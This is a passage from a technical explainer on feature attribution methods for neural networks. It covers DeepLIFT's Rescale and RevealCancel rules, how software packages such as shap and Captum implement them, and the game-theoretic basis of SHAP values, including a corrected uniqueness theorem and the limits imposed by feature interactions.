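DeepLIFT's rule for choosing multipliers depends on the kind of unit. The Linear rule applies to a weighted sum, y = b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. The bias b is the same on both runs, so it cancels, and the difference Δy is the sum of the terms wᵢΔxᵢ. The contribution of xᵢ is therefore wᵢΔxᵢ, and its multiplier is the weight wᵢ.

The Rescale rule covers functions of a single input, such as ReLU. Completeness leaves no choice here, since the only input must receive the whole difference:

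m(x, y) = Δy / Δx

This ratio is the slope of the straight line between the reference point and the actual point on a graph of the function. If Δx is close to zero, the division becomes unreliable, so DeepLIFT uses the ordinary gradient instead.

In the saturated network, the quantity inside the ReLU falls from 1 at the reference to −1 at the input (1, 1), and the ReLU's output falls from 1 to 0, so the ReLU's multiplier is (−1)/(−2) = ½. Each input has a weight of −1 into the ReLU, and the ReLU has a weight of −1 into y, so each input gets a score of (−1) × ½ × (−1) × 1 = 0.5. In the threshold example, with a reference of 0, the score is 0.1 at x = 10.1 and grows steadily as x increases.

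The two-feature network from the first section works the same way. The last ReLU receives 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 at the input (3, 1) and −1 at the reference. Its input rises by 2 and its output by 1, so the multiplier is again ½. x₁ contributes 3 to the sum inside the ReLU and x₂ contributes −1. Halving these gives scores of 1.5 for x₁ and −0.5 for x₂.

Two older backward methods, guided backpropagation and deconvolutional networks, discard negative signals at a ReLU. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that both therefore give x₂ a score of zero at every input to this network, although raising x₂ can lower the output.

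### Logits and the softmax

Shrikumar and colleagues explain the logit because, as the first section showed, completeness makes features share a probability that cannot exceed 1. With several classes, however, adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax output unchanged, so a feature that adds 5 to each logit would score 5 for every class without affecting any of the probabilities. Subtracting the feature's mean contribution over all the classes corrects this, which gives this feature a score of 0 for every class. If another feature contributes 4, 4 and 1 to three logits, its mean is 3 and its adjusted scores are 1, 1 and −2.

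### The RevealCancel rule

Rescale can still hide a feature that matters. A network can compute the smaller of two numbers with a single ReLU:

min(i₁, i₂) = i₁ − ReLU(i₁ − i₂)

With an input of (3, 1) and a reference of (0, 0), the ReLU receives 2 and outputs 2. Both values are 0 at the reference, so the Rescale multiplier is 1, and i₁ contributes 3 to the ReLU's output while i₂ contributes −1. The network subtracts the ReLU's output from i₁, so the final contributions are 3 − 3 = 0 for i₁ and 0 + 1 = 1 for i₂. Rescale therefore attributes the whole output to i₂, the smaller input, although setting either input to 0 would make the output 0. The gradient and integrated gradients also attribute the output only to i₂.

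The cause is that the positive and negative contributions to the ReLU partly cancel before Rescale looks at them. RevealCancel keeps them apart. Let x⁰ be the reference input to a function f, Δx⁺ the sum of the positive contributions to its input and Δx⁻ the sum of the negative ones. The rule gives the positive part the average of two effects, one without the negative part and one with it:

Δy⁺ = ½ [f(x⁰ + Δx⁺) − f(x⁰)] + ½ [f(x⁰ + Δx⁻ + Δx⁺) − f(x⁰ + Δx⁻)]

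It treats the negative part in the same way:

Δy⁻ = ½ [f(x⁰ + Δx⁻) − f(x⁰)] + ½ [f(x⁰ + Δx⁺ + Δx⁻) − f(x⁰ + Δx⁺)]

The positive and negative parts now have separate multipliers, Δy⁺/Δx⁺ and Δy⁻/Δx⁻. In the layers between nonlinearities, the Linear rule assigns each term wᵢΔxᵢ to one part or the other by its sign. If a unit's positive and negative parts cancel exactly, its term has no sign, so DeepLIFT passes half of the unit's weight to each part to keep either from getting lost.

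For the minimum of i₁ = 3 and i₂ = 1, the positive part of the ReLU's input is 3 and the negative part is −1. Adding the positive part raises the ReLU's output from 0 to 3 when the negative part is absent and from 0 to 2 when it is present, an average change of 2.5. Adding the negative part leaves the output at 0 when the positive part is absent and lowers it from 3 to 2 when it is present, an average change of −0.5. The network subtracts the ReLU's output from i₁, so i₁ contributes 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 and i₂ contributes 0 − (−0.5) = 0.5.

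Averaging over the two orders is the Shapley value calculation with two players, the inputs that push the unit up and those that push it down. RevealCancel then divides each group's value among its features in proportion to their contributions to the unit's input. For ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) at (2, 1), both features push upwards and the output rises by 2, so RevealCancel gives them 1.33 and 0.67. The exact Shapley values are 1.5 and 0.5, because only x₁ can pass the threshold alone.

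RevealCancel also has a drawback when a unit is off. Suppose a ReLU receives −2 at the reference, and the input adds positive contributions of 3 and negative ones of −2.5. The total is −1.5, so the unit stays at zero and Rescale passes nothing back. RevealCancel takes into account that the positive part alone would have switched the unit on, so it assigns 0.5 to the positive part and −0.5 to the negative part. If the contributions were only noise, the features still receive meaningless scores.

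### One function, two sets of scores

The first section introduced a second network that computes the same function as the two-feature network but subtracts the 1 earlier:

ReLU( ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂) )

The table compares the two networks at the input (3, 1), with (0, 0) as the reference. The first three rows show the Rescale multipliers.

| | Original network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU of x₁ | Input up 3, output up 3: multiplier 1 | Input up 3, output up 2: multiplier ⅔ |
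| ReLU of x₂ | Input up 1, output up 1: multiplier 1 | Input up 1, output up 1: multiplier 1 |
| Last ReLU | Input up 2, output up 1: multiplier ½ | Input up 1, output up 1: multiplier 1 |
| Rescale scores | 1.5 and −0.5 | 2 and −1 |
| RevealCancel scores | 1.5 and −0.5 | 1.5 and −0.5 |

In both networks, a ReLU removes the part of the change that falls below its threshold, and the position of the bias determines which features' contributions shrink. In the original network, this happens in the last ReLU, after the two features have been combined, so Rescale halves both contributions. In the second network, it happens in the ReLU that receives only x₁, so the contribution of x₁ falls from 3 to 2 while that of x₂ stays at −1.

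Sundararajan and colleagues regard this as a fundamental weakness, because they define attribution as assigning credit for the output to the input features, regardless of how the network connects them. They trace the failure to the chain rule, which holds for gradients but, they write, not for finite differences in general. The rule does hold for finite differences in a chain of single-input functions, because the intermediate differences cancel. The problem arises when a unit combines several inputs and the effect of a later nonlinearity has to be divided among them.

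RevealCancel gives identical scores for this pair of networks, but it doesn't remove the problem. For example, two networks can compute the minimum of three inputs in different orders. Suppose the inputs are (3, 2, 1) and the reference is all zeros. If a network takes the minimum of the first two inputs and then compares the result with the third, RevealCancel gives scores of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. If the network starts with the last two inputs instead, the scores are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Both networks compute the same function, but the two inputs compared first split half of the total score, and the remaining input gets the other half.

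The objection may matter little in practice. Kundaje Lab cites independent researchers who found a very high correlation between Rescale scores and integrated gradients. Integrated gradients depends only on the function a network computes, so Rescale scores that follow it closely cannot differ much between equivalent networks. This is reassuring for networks like those in the comparison, but scores can correlate highly across many features and still have large errors on a few.

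Another reply is that someone may want to know how a particular network computes its output, and two networks with different wiring compute it differently. That is a reasonable aim, but it changes what the scores mean. If a feature's score changed after retraining, a user could no longer conclude that the model now responds differently to the feature.

Implementation invariance is also not enough on its own. Integrated gradients has this property, but for the minimum of two inputs it gives all the credit to one of them, as Rescale does. Exact Shapley values are implementation invariant and split the credit between the two inputs, but they require many more runs of the network. DeepLIFT is faster, but its results depend partly on how the network is wired.

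### Finding motifs in simulated DNA

Shrikumar and colleagues tested the rules on a genomics problem. Proteins that regulate genes bind to short patterns in DNA, called motifs, and the attributions for a network that predicts binding may reveal these motifs. Nobody knows all the motifs that matter in real DNA, so the researchers generated sequences for which they knew the relevant motifs.

Each sequence had 200 letters drawn at random, with probabilities of 0.3 for A and T and 0.2 for C and G. The researchers then inserted up to three copies each of the motifs for two proteins, GATA1 and TAL1. A quarter of the sequences contained both motifs, a quarter only GATA1, a quarter only TAL1 and a quarter neither. They trained one network to predict whether each sequence contained both motifs, whether it contained GATA1 and whether it contained TAL1. The network had two convolutional layers, which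 slide small pattern detectors along the sequence, followed by an averaging step and one fully connected layer. The reference had the expected frequency of each letter at every position.

For each test sequence, the researchers found the five best matches to each motif and added up the scores each method gave to their letters. A good method should give TAL1 matches low scores for the GATA1 question and high scores for the TAL1 question, with stronger matches scoring higher. For the question about both motifs, it should give matches to both high scores, and higher ones when the motifs occur together.

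The gradient-based methods, gradient times input and a version of guided backpropagation, showed the threshold problem. Their scores jumped at a certain match strength and then hardly increased, so weak chance matches, such as CAGTTG in place of CAGATG, could receive very high scores. Guided backpropagation also gave TAL1 positive scores for the GATA1 question and did not show that the two motifs work together.

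The three versions of DeepLIFT differed mainly on the question about both motifs:

| Version | Strong TAL1 matches when both motifs are present | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| Rescale in all layers | Missed some, with scores of zero or less | Less than RevealCancel in all layers |
| RevealCancel in all layers | Missed none | Highlighted letters outside the motifs |
| RevealCancel in the fully connected layer, Rescale in the convolutional layers | Missed none | Less than RevealCancel in all layers |

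Gradient times input and integrated gradients also missed some of these matches. This is probably because checking for two motifs together resembles taking a minimum, since the answer is yes only if both are present, and all three methods can give one input all the credit for a minimum. The noise has a different cause, which is that RevealCancel passes scores back even through convolutional neurons that stay off. If these neurons detect motifs, the ones that stay off have probably received only random letters.

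The results support the reasoning behind both rules, but they don't provide a way to choose between them in advance. Replacing RevealCancel with Rescale in some layers made the results worse on handwritten digits but better on DNA, and the explanation for this difference came only after the results were known. The DNA test also assumes that the network learned the rule used to label the sequences. If it relied partly on weak chance matches, a faithful attribution would have to highlight them.

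### Max pooling and gates

The rules above cover weighted sums and functions of one input. Many networks contain other operations, such as max pooling, which passes on only the largest of a group of values. Shrikumar and colleagues listed max pooling among their open questions in 2017.

For the maximum of several units, the 2016 version of DeepLIFT gave the whole difference to the unit with the largest value on the actual input. This rule can fail. Suppose two units have the values 5 and 3 at the reference and 1 and 3 on the input, so the maximum falls from 5 to 3. The second unit is now the largest, but its value hasn't changed, so no multiplier can give it a contribution of −2. The shap package, the software that accompanies SHAP, uses a better rule. According to Kundaje Lab, it assigns the change either to the unit that is largest on the input or to the one that was largest at the reference.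 In this example, the first unit, whose fall caused the change, gets −2.

Products cause a similar difficulty. Recurrent networks use gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that multiply a signal, and both the gate and the signal depend on the input. Shrikumar and colleagues proposed in 2016 that the multiplier for each factor should be the average of the other factor's reference and actual values. If a gate rises from 0.2 to 0.8 and its signal from 1 to 5, the product rises from 0.2 to 4, a difference of 3.8. The gate's contribution is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and the signal's is 4 × 0.5 = 2, which add up to 3.8. Multiplying each factor's difference by its ordinary gradient at the actual input would give 3.0 and 3.2, a total of 6.2.

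Kundaje Lab describes an implementation for language tasks that instead treats the gate as a fixed weight and gives all the credit to the signal. A gate that responds to a word such as "not" would then seem unimportant, even if it changed the prediction completely.

### What the software computes

For functions of one input, shap and Captum, a library of attribution methods for PyTorch, implement only the Rescale rule. Koenen and Wright (2023), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, explain why RevealCancel is hard to add. Such packages change the gradient calculation one layer at a time as it runs, which works only for rules that don't depend on the layers before and after. RevealCancel needs the positive and negative parts from the preceding layer. The original DeepLIFT package and innsight, Koenen and Wright's own package for R, avoid the problem by building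 their own copy of the network. However, the original package supports few types of layer, and its documentation lists Keras 2.2.4 and TensorFlow 1.14 as the tested versions.

Packages that share the Rescale rule can still handle other operations differently. DeepExplain, an earlier package whose approach shap's version builds on, uses ordinary gradients for products. The DeepLIFT code in PyHealth, a library for models of health data, applies Rescale to elementwise functions such as ReLU and uses ordinary gradients for all other operations. Ordinary gradients are exact for weighted sums but not for products or max pooling.

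| Package | Products of two changing values | Max pooling |
|---|---|---|
| shap | Averages the two orders | Unit largest on the input or at the reference |
| Captum | Averages the two orders | Unit largest on the input or at the reference |
| DeepExplain | Ordinary gradient | Ordinary gradient |
| PyHealth | Ordinary gradient | Ordinary gradient |

For the basic layers, implementations agree well. Koenen and Wright compared several packages on 1,600 untrained networks with 16 inputs each, and most DeepLIFT results were the same up to rounding. Some Rescale scores differed by up to 0.001, but only in networks with a saturating function, where the calculation can divide by very small numbers. For networks with max pooling, the shap package gave different results from Captum and innsight, which handled max pooling differently at the time. Captum's current code uses the same kind of rule as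 shap, so this difference may have disappeared.

In Captum, the choice of rule can also bring back the problem of equivalent networks. If a network calculates a minimum from a subtraction and a ReLU, the code applies Rescale and gives i₁ and i₂ scores of 0 and 1 at (3, 1). If the network calls PyTorch's built-in minimum function, the code averages over the two orders and gives each input 0.5, so i₁ appears to matter only in the second version, even though both perform the same operation.

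### Attention and normalisation

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, combine several of these difficulties. An attention layer multiplies two sets of numbers calculated from the tokens, turns the results into weights with a softmax, and multiplies a third set of numbers by those weights. Both factors in each multiplication change with the input, so Captum extends the rule for products to matrices, and each factor's multiplier uses the average of the other's actual and reference values.

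The softmax is harder, because each of its outputs depends on all the logits. Captum subtracts the largest logit from all of them to keep the numbers small, then exponentiates the results and divides each by their sum. For the subtraction, the code treats each result as if it depended only on its own logit, which can leave every logit with a score of zero even when the probabilities change. Suppose two logits move from (0, 0) to (2, 0), which raises the first probability from 0.50 to 0.88. After the subtraction, they are (0, 0) at the reference and (0, −2) on the input. The first logit has changed but its shifted value has not, so by this calculation its multiplier is zero, and so is its score. The second logit's shifted value has changed but the logit itself has not, so its score is also zero.

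Transformers also contain normalisation layers, which subtract the mean of a group of numbers and divide by a measure of their spread. Captum has rules for the separate steps, such as squaring and multiplying. It lists none for PyTorch's built-in normalisation layer or for PyTorch's fused attention function, which performs the whole attention calculation in one call. For operations without a rule, the backward pass uses the ordinary gradient, and completeness may fail. Recurrent networks have a similar limitation because Captum cannot reach the functions inside PyTorch's built-in versions.

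Such failures can be very large. Lightrun's *pytorch captum large deeplift delta with bert explicit softmax init* reproduces a 2020 discussion about BERT, a transformer for text, trained to classify film reviews. The scores missed the required total by 1,294,020. After the user changed the model's code and the normalisation, the gap was still about 8.5. These figures may not apply to the current version of Captum, which has special rules for more operations. But the code can report the gap for each prediction, so a user who applies DeepLIFT to a transformer should check it. A large gap shows that something has gone wrong, though the scores can still be wrong when the gap is small, because errors can cancel.

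Programmers often use one ReLU object at several points in a network, which can cause another failure that is easier to notice. Captum stores the two values it needs for each object, so reuse can make it stop with an error. Creating a separate object for each use fixes this.

### DeepLIFT in genomics software

The original DeepLIFT package has a setting for genomics called "GenomicsDefault", which uses RevealCancel in the fully connected layers and Rescale in the convolutional ones, the combination that worked best on the simulated DNA. Kundaje Lab shuffles the letters of each real sequence to create several references, then averages the scores over them. Each reference adds to the running time, so DeepLIFT's speed matters more.

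Kundaje Lab directs users to other software for networks that the original package cannot handle. For genomics researchers who want to pass the scores to TF-MoDISco, a motif discovery tool, the lab offers a modified version of Deep SHAP, the DeepLIFT-based method in the shap package. It supports more kinds of network, but the shap package has only the Rescale rule, so researchers who use this version lose the rule that recovered the missed TAL1 motifs in the simulation.

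## How SHAP divides a prediction among features

SHAP adds the features one at a time, records how much each one changes the output, and averages each feature's changes over all possible orders. This extends the averaging in DeepLIFT's RevealCancel rule from single units to the whole prediction, and treats each feature separately.

Lloyd Shapley proposed this rule in 1953 for games in which some groups of players could earn more than others. Statisticians used it well before SHAP. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) traces this use to work from 1987 and 2001 on how much each input contributes to the fit of a linear regression. Štrumbelj and Kononenko later used the rule to explain single predictions.

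### Orders of arrival

The table follows the output of the two-feature network through both possible orders:

| Order | Change when x₁ arrives | Change when x₂ arrives |
|---|---|---|
| x₁, then x₂ | 0 to 2: +2 | 2 to 1: −1 |
| x₂, then x₁ | 0 to 1: +1 | 0 to 0: 0 |
| Average | 1.5 | −0.5 |

The averages are the Shapley values. They satisfy completeness because every order starts at the output for the empty mask and ends at the prediction, so the changes in each row add up to 1.

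With M features there are M! orders, but many of them repeat the same comparison. The change when feature i arrives depends only on which features are already there, not on the order in which they came. The calculation can therefore run over subsets instead:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every subset S of the other features. |S| is the number of features in S, and the value function v gives the model's output when only the features in a subset are present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. There are |S|! ways to arrange the features before i and (M − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange those after it.

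For example, Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues (2021), in *Shapley Residuals*, use the model x₁ + 2x₂x₃ at the input (1, 1, 1). With a reference of zeros, the score of x₂ comes from four subsets:

| Features already present | Orders, out of 6 | Weight | Change when x₂ arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1/3 | 0 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1/6 | 0 |
| x₃ | 1 | 1/6 | 2 |
| x₁ and x₃ | 2 | 1/3 | 2 |

The score is 2/6 + 2/3 = 1. Feature x₃ also gets 1 because it plays the same part in the model, and x₁ gets 1 because it always adds 1. The Banzhaf value uses the same four changes but weights each by ¼.

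### Linear models

In a linear model, the order of arrival makes no difference. Suppose that f(x) = b + w₁x₁ + … + w_M x_M, and that an absent feature takes its average value, E[xᵢ], whatever the other features are. When feature i arrives, the term wᵢE[xᵢ] becomes wᵢxᵢ and nothing else changes. Its score is therefore

φᵢ = wᵢ (xᵢ − E[xᵢ])

The base value φ₀ is the output with all features absent, which is the model's mean prediction, b + w₁E[x₁] + … + w_M E[x_M]. Lundberg and Lee's corollary on linear models gives φ₀ = b instead, which is correct only if the other terms sum to zero, as they do when every feature has a mean of zero. Otherwise the explanation violates completeness.

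For example, a model might predict the price of a house, in thousands, as 50 + 3 × area − 2 × age. The average house has 80 square metres and is 20 years old, so the mean prediction is 250. For a 10-year-old house of 100 square metres, the model predicts 330. Area gets a score of 3 × (100 − 80) = 60 and age gets −2 × (10 − 20) = 20. The age score is positive despite the negative weight because the house is newer than average. Adding both scores to the mean prediction gives 250 + 60 + 20 = 330. If the base value were the intercept of 50 instead of the mean prediction, the total would be only 130.

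### The uniqueness theorem

Shapley proved that his rule is the only one with four properties: completeness, symmetry, additivity and the dummy property. Additivity means that a player's score in the sum of two games is the sum of the player's scores in each game. The dummy property means that a player who never changes the payoff gets a score of zero.

Sarpong and Commey outline the proof. Any value function that is zero when no features are present is a weighted sum of simple games. In each simple game, the value is 1 if every feature in a particular group is present and 0 otherwise. The features in the group are interchangeable, so symmetry and completeness require them to share the 1 equally, and all other features get zero. By additivity, a feature's score in the full game is the weighted sum of its shares in the simple games. The two-feature network is 2 times the game for x₁ alone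 minus the game for x₁ and x₂ together, so x₁ gets 2 − ½ = 1.5 and x₂ gets −½.

Lundberg and Lee's theorem has a different list. It states that only one explanation of additive form has these three properties:

- local accuracy, which is completeness;
- missingness, which means that a feature absent from the original input gets zero;
- consistency, which means that a feature's score cannot fall if none of its effects does.

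Missingness matters only when the mask has entries for features the input lacks, such as words that do not occur in a review. Both features are present in the two-feature network, so missingness has no effect there.

Lundberg and Lee concluded from the theorem that any additive method not based on Shapley values must violate local accuracy or consistency, which would give users a strong reason to choose SHAP. But they relied on a theorem that the game theorist H. Peyton Young proved in 1985, which also assumes symmetry. They left that assumption out because, they argued in their supplement, consistency already implies symmetry.

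### A counterexample with a fixed order

*Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, shows that consistency does not imply symmetry. The counterexample is a method that adds the features in one fixed order, the same for every model, and assigns each feature the change in the model's output when that feature is added.

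In the two-feature network, adding x₁ first gives scores of 2 and −1. The method satisfies all three properties:

- The scores sum to 1, because the changes lead from the empty mask to the full one.
- No feature is missing from the input, and in general the method gives missing features zero.
- Each score is the feature's effect in one particular subset. If a new model has effects at least as large in every subset, they are at least as large in this one, so the score cannot fall.

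Adding x₂ first gives 1 and 0, which also satisfies the properties. So does any fixed mixture of the two orders, such as 70% of one and 30% of the other. The three properties therefore allow infinitely many methods, and the Shapley value is the one that weights both orders equally.

Adding features in a fixed order violates symmetry when two features are interchangeable. Van Batenburg uses a model that outputs 0 for no features, 1 for either feature alone and 3 for both. Symmetry requires 1.5 for each feature, but a fixed order gives 1 to the feature added first and 2 to the other. Consistency cannot prevent this because it only compares the same feature across two models, while symmetry concerns two features in the same model. Van Batenburg argues that the proof by Lundberg and Lee fails where it swaps two features and assumes that the result still holds, which already requires symmetry.

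Adding symmetry repairs the theorem, but applying it to missing features causes a problem. Suppose an input contains one feature and lacks another, and the model outputs 0 with neither feature, 1 with either alone and 2 with both. Missingness requires an attribution of zero for the absent feature. Symmetry would then require zero for the present feature too, although it raised the output from 0 to 1. Van Batenburg therefore applies symmetry and consistency only to features that are present in the input. By Young's theorem, the Shapley value is the only solution that satisfies these two restricted conditions together with local accuracy and missingness.

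The thesis also corrects the formula in Lundberg and Lee's theorem. As printed, it multiplies the weight for a subset without feature i by the change for a subset that includes it. If every feature is present in the input, the formula contains the factorial of −1, which is undefined. Lundberg and Lee give the correct weights earlier in the same paper, where they describe an older method.

This doesn't change any SHAP value, since Shapley values satisfy symmetry. But the claim that every other additive method violates local accuracy or consistency does not hold. As recently as 2026, Sarpong and Commey repeated the original version of the theorem in a survey.

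Integrated gradients has a similar history. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that other researchers found counterexamples to the original claim that it is the only method satisfying a particular set of conditions. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that it is unique under other sets of conditions, one of which includes the requirement that changing a feature's units leave the scores unchanged.

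Describing the Shapley value in terms of paths makes it easier to compare with integrated gradients. Each order of arrival is a path from the reference to the input that changes one feature at a time. In the two-feature network, one path runs from (0, 0) through (3, 0) to (3, 1), and the other runs through (0, 1). The Shapley value averages over all such paths, the fixed-order method uses only one, and integrated gradients follows the straight line between the endpoints.

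### What the theorem establishes

Under the repaired theorem, only one division has these properties once the value function is fixed. The theorem does not determine which value function to use. The main options, marginal and conditional value functions, can give different scores for the same prediction, and each set of scores is the unique solution for its own value function.

The theorem also doesn't justify the properties themselves, so each needs its own defence. The case for consistency is fairly strong. A method could satisfy completeness, symmetry and the dummy property by giving an equal share to every feature that ever affects the output. In the two-feature network, x₁ and x₂ would each get 0.5, even though x₂ never raises the output. This method violates consistency because a change in the effects of x₁ would also change the score of x₂, even if the effects of x₂ stayed the same.

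Kumar and colleagues use a similar equal division in their critique of additivity. They quote a game theory textbook that describes additivity as "mathematically convenient" but harder to justify than the other conditions, because it is unclear what the sum of two games means. Young's theorem answers part of this criticism by replacing additivity and the dummy property with consistency. However, Shapley values are additive even when additivity is not assumed, so any objection to its consequences still applies.

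Some researchers have deliberately dropped the symmetry requirement. Frye, Feige and Rowat proposed in 2019 to average only over orders that agree with what is known about causes, so that a cause always comes before its effects. If x₁ were known to cause x₂ in the two-feature network, the only permitted order would give scores of 2 and −1. The fixed order in the counterexample is therefore a serious option when there is a reason for it. Kumar and colleagues consider the scores' heavy dependence on prior knowledge about the features a significant limitation of this approach.

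Users may also expect properties that the theorem does not include. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) calls a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction. It proves that, for functions of true-or-false inputs, Shapley values can rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one.

A simpler case shows how an irrelevant feature can get a nonzero score. Suppose a model outputs 1 if x₁ or x₂ is 1 and 0 otherwise, and the input is (1, 0). The value of x₁ alone guarantees the output, so x₂ is irrelevant in this sense. If absent features are equally likely to be 0 or 1, the average output is 0.75 when neither value is known, 1 when only x₁ is known, 0.5 when only x₂ is known and 1 when both are known. The Shapley values are therefore 0.375 for x₁ and −0.125 for x₂.

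The negative score is calculated correctly. Learning only that x₂ is 0 lowers the expected output, and the score includes that effect. But Shapley values are unsuitable for finding out which feature values guaranteed the prediction.

### Interactions between features

Shapley values also do not show whether features act separately or only together. At (1, 1, 1), each feature in the example x₁ + 2x₂x₃ has a Shapley value of 1, as does each feature in the model x₁ + x₂ + x₃. Both models output 3, but if x₂ rises from 1 to 2, the first model's output rises to 5 and the second's to 4.

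Interactions between features can cancel a real effect, leaving a Shapley value of zero. Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues give the example of a model that admits university applicants if g + d − 2gd is positive, where g is −1 for men and 1 for everyone else, and d is 1 or −1 for the two departments. A woman who applies to department 1 gets 0 and is rejected, while a man who applies there gets 2 and is admitted. If both features average zero in the data, the woman's gender raises the output by 1 when it is added before department and lowers it by 1 when it is added after. Its Shapley value is therefore zero, and an auditor who looked only at her Shapley values would miss the discrimination.

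Kumar and colleagues (2020) make a related point about a model that multiplies d independent features, each with an average of zero. The expected output stays at zero until the last feature is added, then jumps to the prediction. Each feature is added last in 1/d of the orders, so each gets f(x)/d regardless of its value. For the input (10, 0.1), the output is 1 and both features get 0.5. Yet raising the second feature by 0.1 would double the output, while raising the first by the same amount would add only 0.01.

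The equal scores are defensible as a division of credit, since removing either factor would make the output zero and there is no reason to credit one more than the other. They don't show what would happen if a feature changed. Any list with one number per feature has this problem, including those from LIME and DeepLIFT, so it is a reason to want more information rather than to prefer one of those methods.

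One remedy is to score interactions separately. Sarpong and Commey describe the Shapley-Taylor index, which assigns scores to groups of features up to a chosen size. With a maximum size of two, the score for a single feature is the change in the prediction when that feature is added first. The score for a pair is the additional effect of having both features present, averaged over the orders in which features can be added.

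| Model and input | Shapley values | Shapley-Taylor index for singles and pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Two-feature network at (3, 1) | x₁: 1.5, x₂: −0.5 | x₁: 2, x₂: 0, pair: −1 |
| x₁ + 2x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1) | 1 each | x₁: 1, x₂ and x₃: 0 each, pair of x₂ and x₃: 2 |
| Admissions model at (1, 1) | 0 each | Gender: 1, department: 1, pair: −2 |

In the two-feature network, these three numbers and the base value reproduce all four outputs, which no list of two scores could do. Adding half of the pair's −1 to each feature's own score gives its Shapley value. The drawback is that the list of scores gets long, because 20 features have 190 pairs. The pair scores also include interactions among three or more features without showing them separately. The Integrated Hessians method provides similar pair scores for integrated gradients.

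Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues suggest a shorter addition, a residual to warn the user when a feature's score depends on interactions. In the two-feature network, the four masks form the corners of a square, and each edge adds one feature. For x₁, the method assigns the effects of x₁, 2 and 1, to the two edges that add x₁, and 0 to the two edges that add x₂. If x₁ had the same effect on both of its edges, values at the corners could match these differences exactly. It does not, so the method finds the closest values by least squares, with the empty mask fixed at 0. The value at the full mask is then 1.5, which is the Shapley value of x₁, and the residual consists of the errors on the four edges, each 0.25 in size.

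A residual of zero means that the feature adds the same amount in every subset, so its score fully describes its contribution. Residuals can also be computed for groups of features. In x₁ + 2x₂x₃, x₂ and x₃ each have a nonzero residual, but the pair has a residual of zero, which shows that they interact only with each other. In the admissions model, the residuals are not zero, so the auditor would see from them that the features had an effect despite their scores of zero.

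### Do people divide credit in the same way?

Lundberg and Lee also tested whether Shapley values match human judgement. They asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to divide an outcome among its causes, then compared the workers' answers with those of the three methods. They assumed that a good explanation should agree with one from a person who understands the model.

In the first test, 30 people divided a patient's sickness score of 2 between two symptoms, fever and cough. The score was 5 for a patient with only one symptom, 2 for a patient with both and 0 for a patient with neither. In the second test, 52 people divided a $5 profit among three men who had answered 5, 4 and 0 quiz questions correctly. The profit depended only on the highest of the three results. Lundberg and Lee report that people's answers agreed much more strongly with SHAP than with the other methods.

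The sickness test is weak evidence for the Shapley value in particular. Each symptom adds 5 if it arrives first and subtracts 3 if it arrives second, so each gets the average, 1. But the symptoms are interchangeable, so any method that satisfies symmetry and completeness would also give each 1, including an equal split that ignores the orders. The test does count against LIME, whose scores here depend on the kernel width. With the package's default width for two columns, plain least squares would give each symptom about 0.13.

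The quiz distinguishes between the possible rules better because they divide the money differently. The Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0, while an equal split would give each man $1.67, and DeepLIFT's 2016 rule for a maximum would give the first man everything. However, the paper reports only the most common answer in each test, which may not be the answer most participants gave.

The quiz is also about fair shares, which Shapley designed his rule to determine. Agreement on how to divide them suggests that people find the division reasonable when they know the full rule behind the outcome, but it doesn't show that they can use the scores to understand a network whose rule they don't know.

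Kumar and colleagues' 2020 paper discusses two later studies of people using SHAP. Kaur and colleagues found that many data scientists misunderstood what a SHAP analysis represents but still used it to decide whether a model was ready to deploy. Weerts and colleagues found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether a prediction was correct.

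## What it means to leave a feature out

The Shapley formula compares outputs with and without a feature, but a network needs a number in every input slot, so anyone applying the formula must choose a value to replace an absent feature. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP, that between them use more than a dozen ways to simulate removing features. DeepLIFT never removes features one by one, but its user makes the same choice when picking a reference.

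| Method and data | What takes the place of an absent feature |
|---|---|
| LIME, images | A grey patch, or another colour or image that the user chooses |
| LIME, text | Nothing: LIME deletes the word and the text gets shorter |
| LIME, tables | A random value from another range of the same column |
| DeepLIFT, handwritten digits | Black, the colour of the empty background |
| DeepLIFT, DNA | Average letter frequencies, or the letters of shuffled copies of the sequence |
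| SHAP | The values from the rows of a background set |

These choices affect what the scores can show. With a black reference, DeepLIFT gives every black pixel a score of zero, because those pixels match the reference. If a network recognises a 3 partly because the left side of the digit is empty, the scores cannot show that the empty space mattered.

The two references for DNA also differ. A network receives each position as four numbers, with a 1 for the letter present and zeros for the others. A reference of average frequencies has 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3 at every position, a mixture that no real sequence contains. A shuffled copy has real letters, in the same proportions as the original. If a network responded only to the number of Gs and Cs in a sequence, its output would be the same for the original and the copy, so the scores would sum to zero. Shuffled references are therefore suited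 to finding motifs, but they hide the overall effect of composition.

Deleting a word from a text is simple if the model only counts words, since that word's count falls to zero. But a network that processes the words in order receives a new sentence. Removing "not" from "The film was not good" leaves a normal sentence with the opposite meaning, but removing "film" leaves an ungrammatical one, and the change in output may be partly due to the broken grammar.

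Covert and colleagues point out that under LIME's rule for tables, the output "without" a feature still depends on the value that LIME removed, because the replacement always comes from another range. In the earlier example of a column spread evenly between −10 and 10, suppose the model returns the column's value. With four ranges, the average output with the column absent is −0.83 if the original value is between 0 and 5, but −2.5 if it is above 5. An output that ignored the column would be the same in both cases.

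### Three value functions

Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, write the most common versions of v(S), the output with only the features in S present, as one formula:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

Here x_S stands for the actual values of the features in S, and X_rest for replacement values of all the others. The versions differ in where the replacement values come from:

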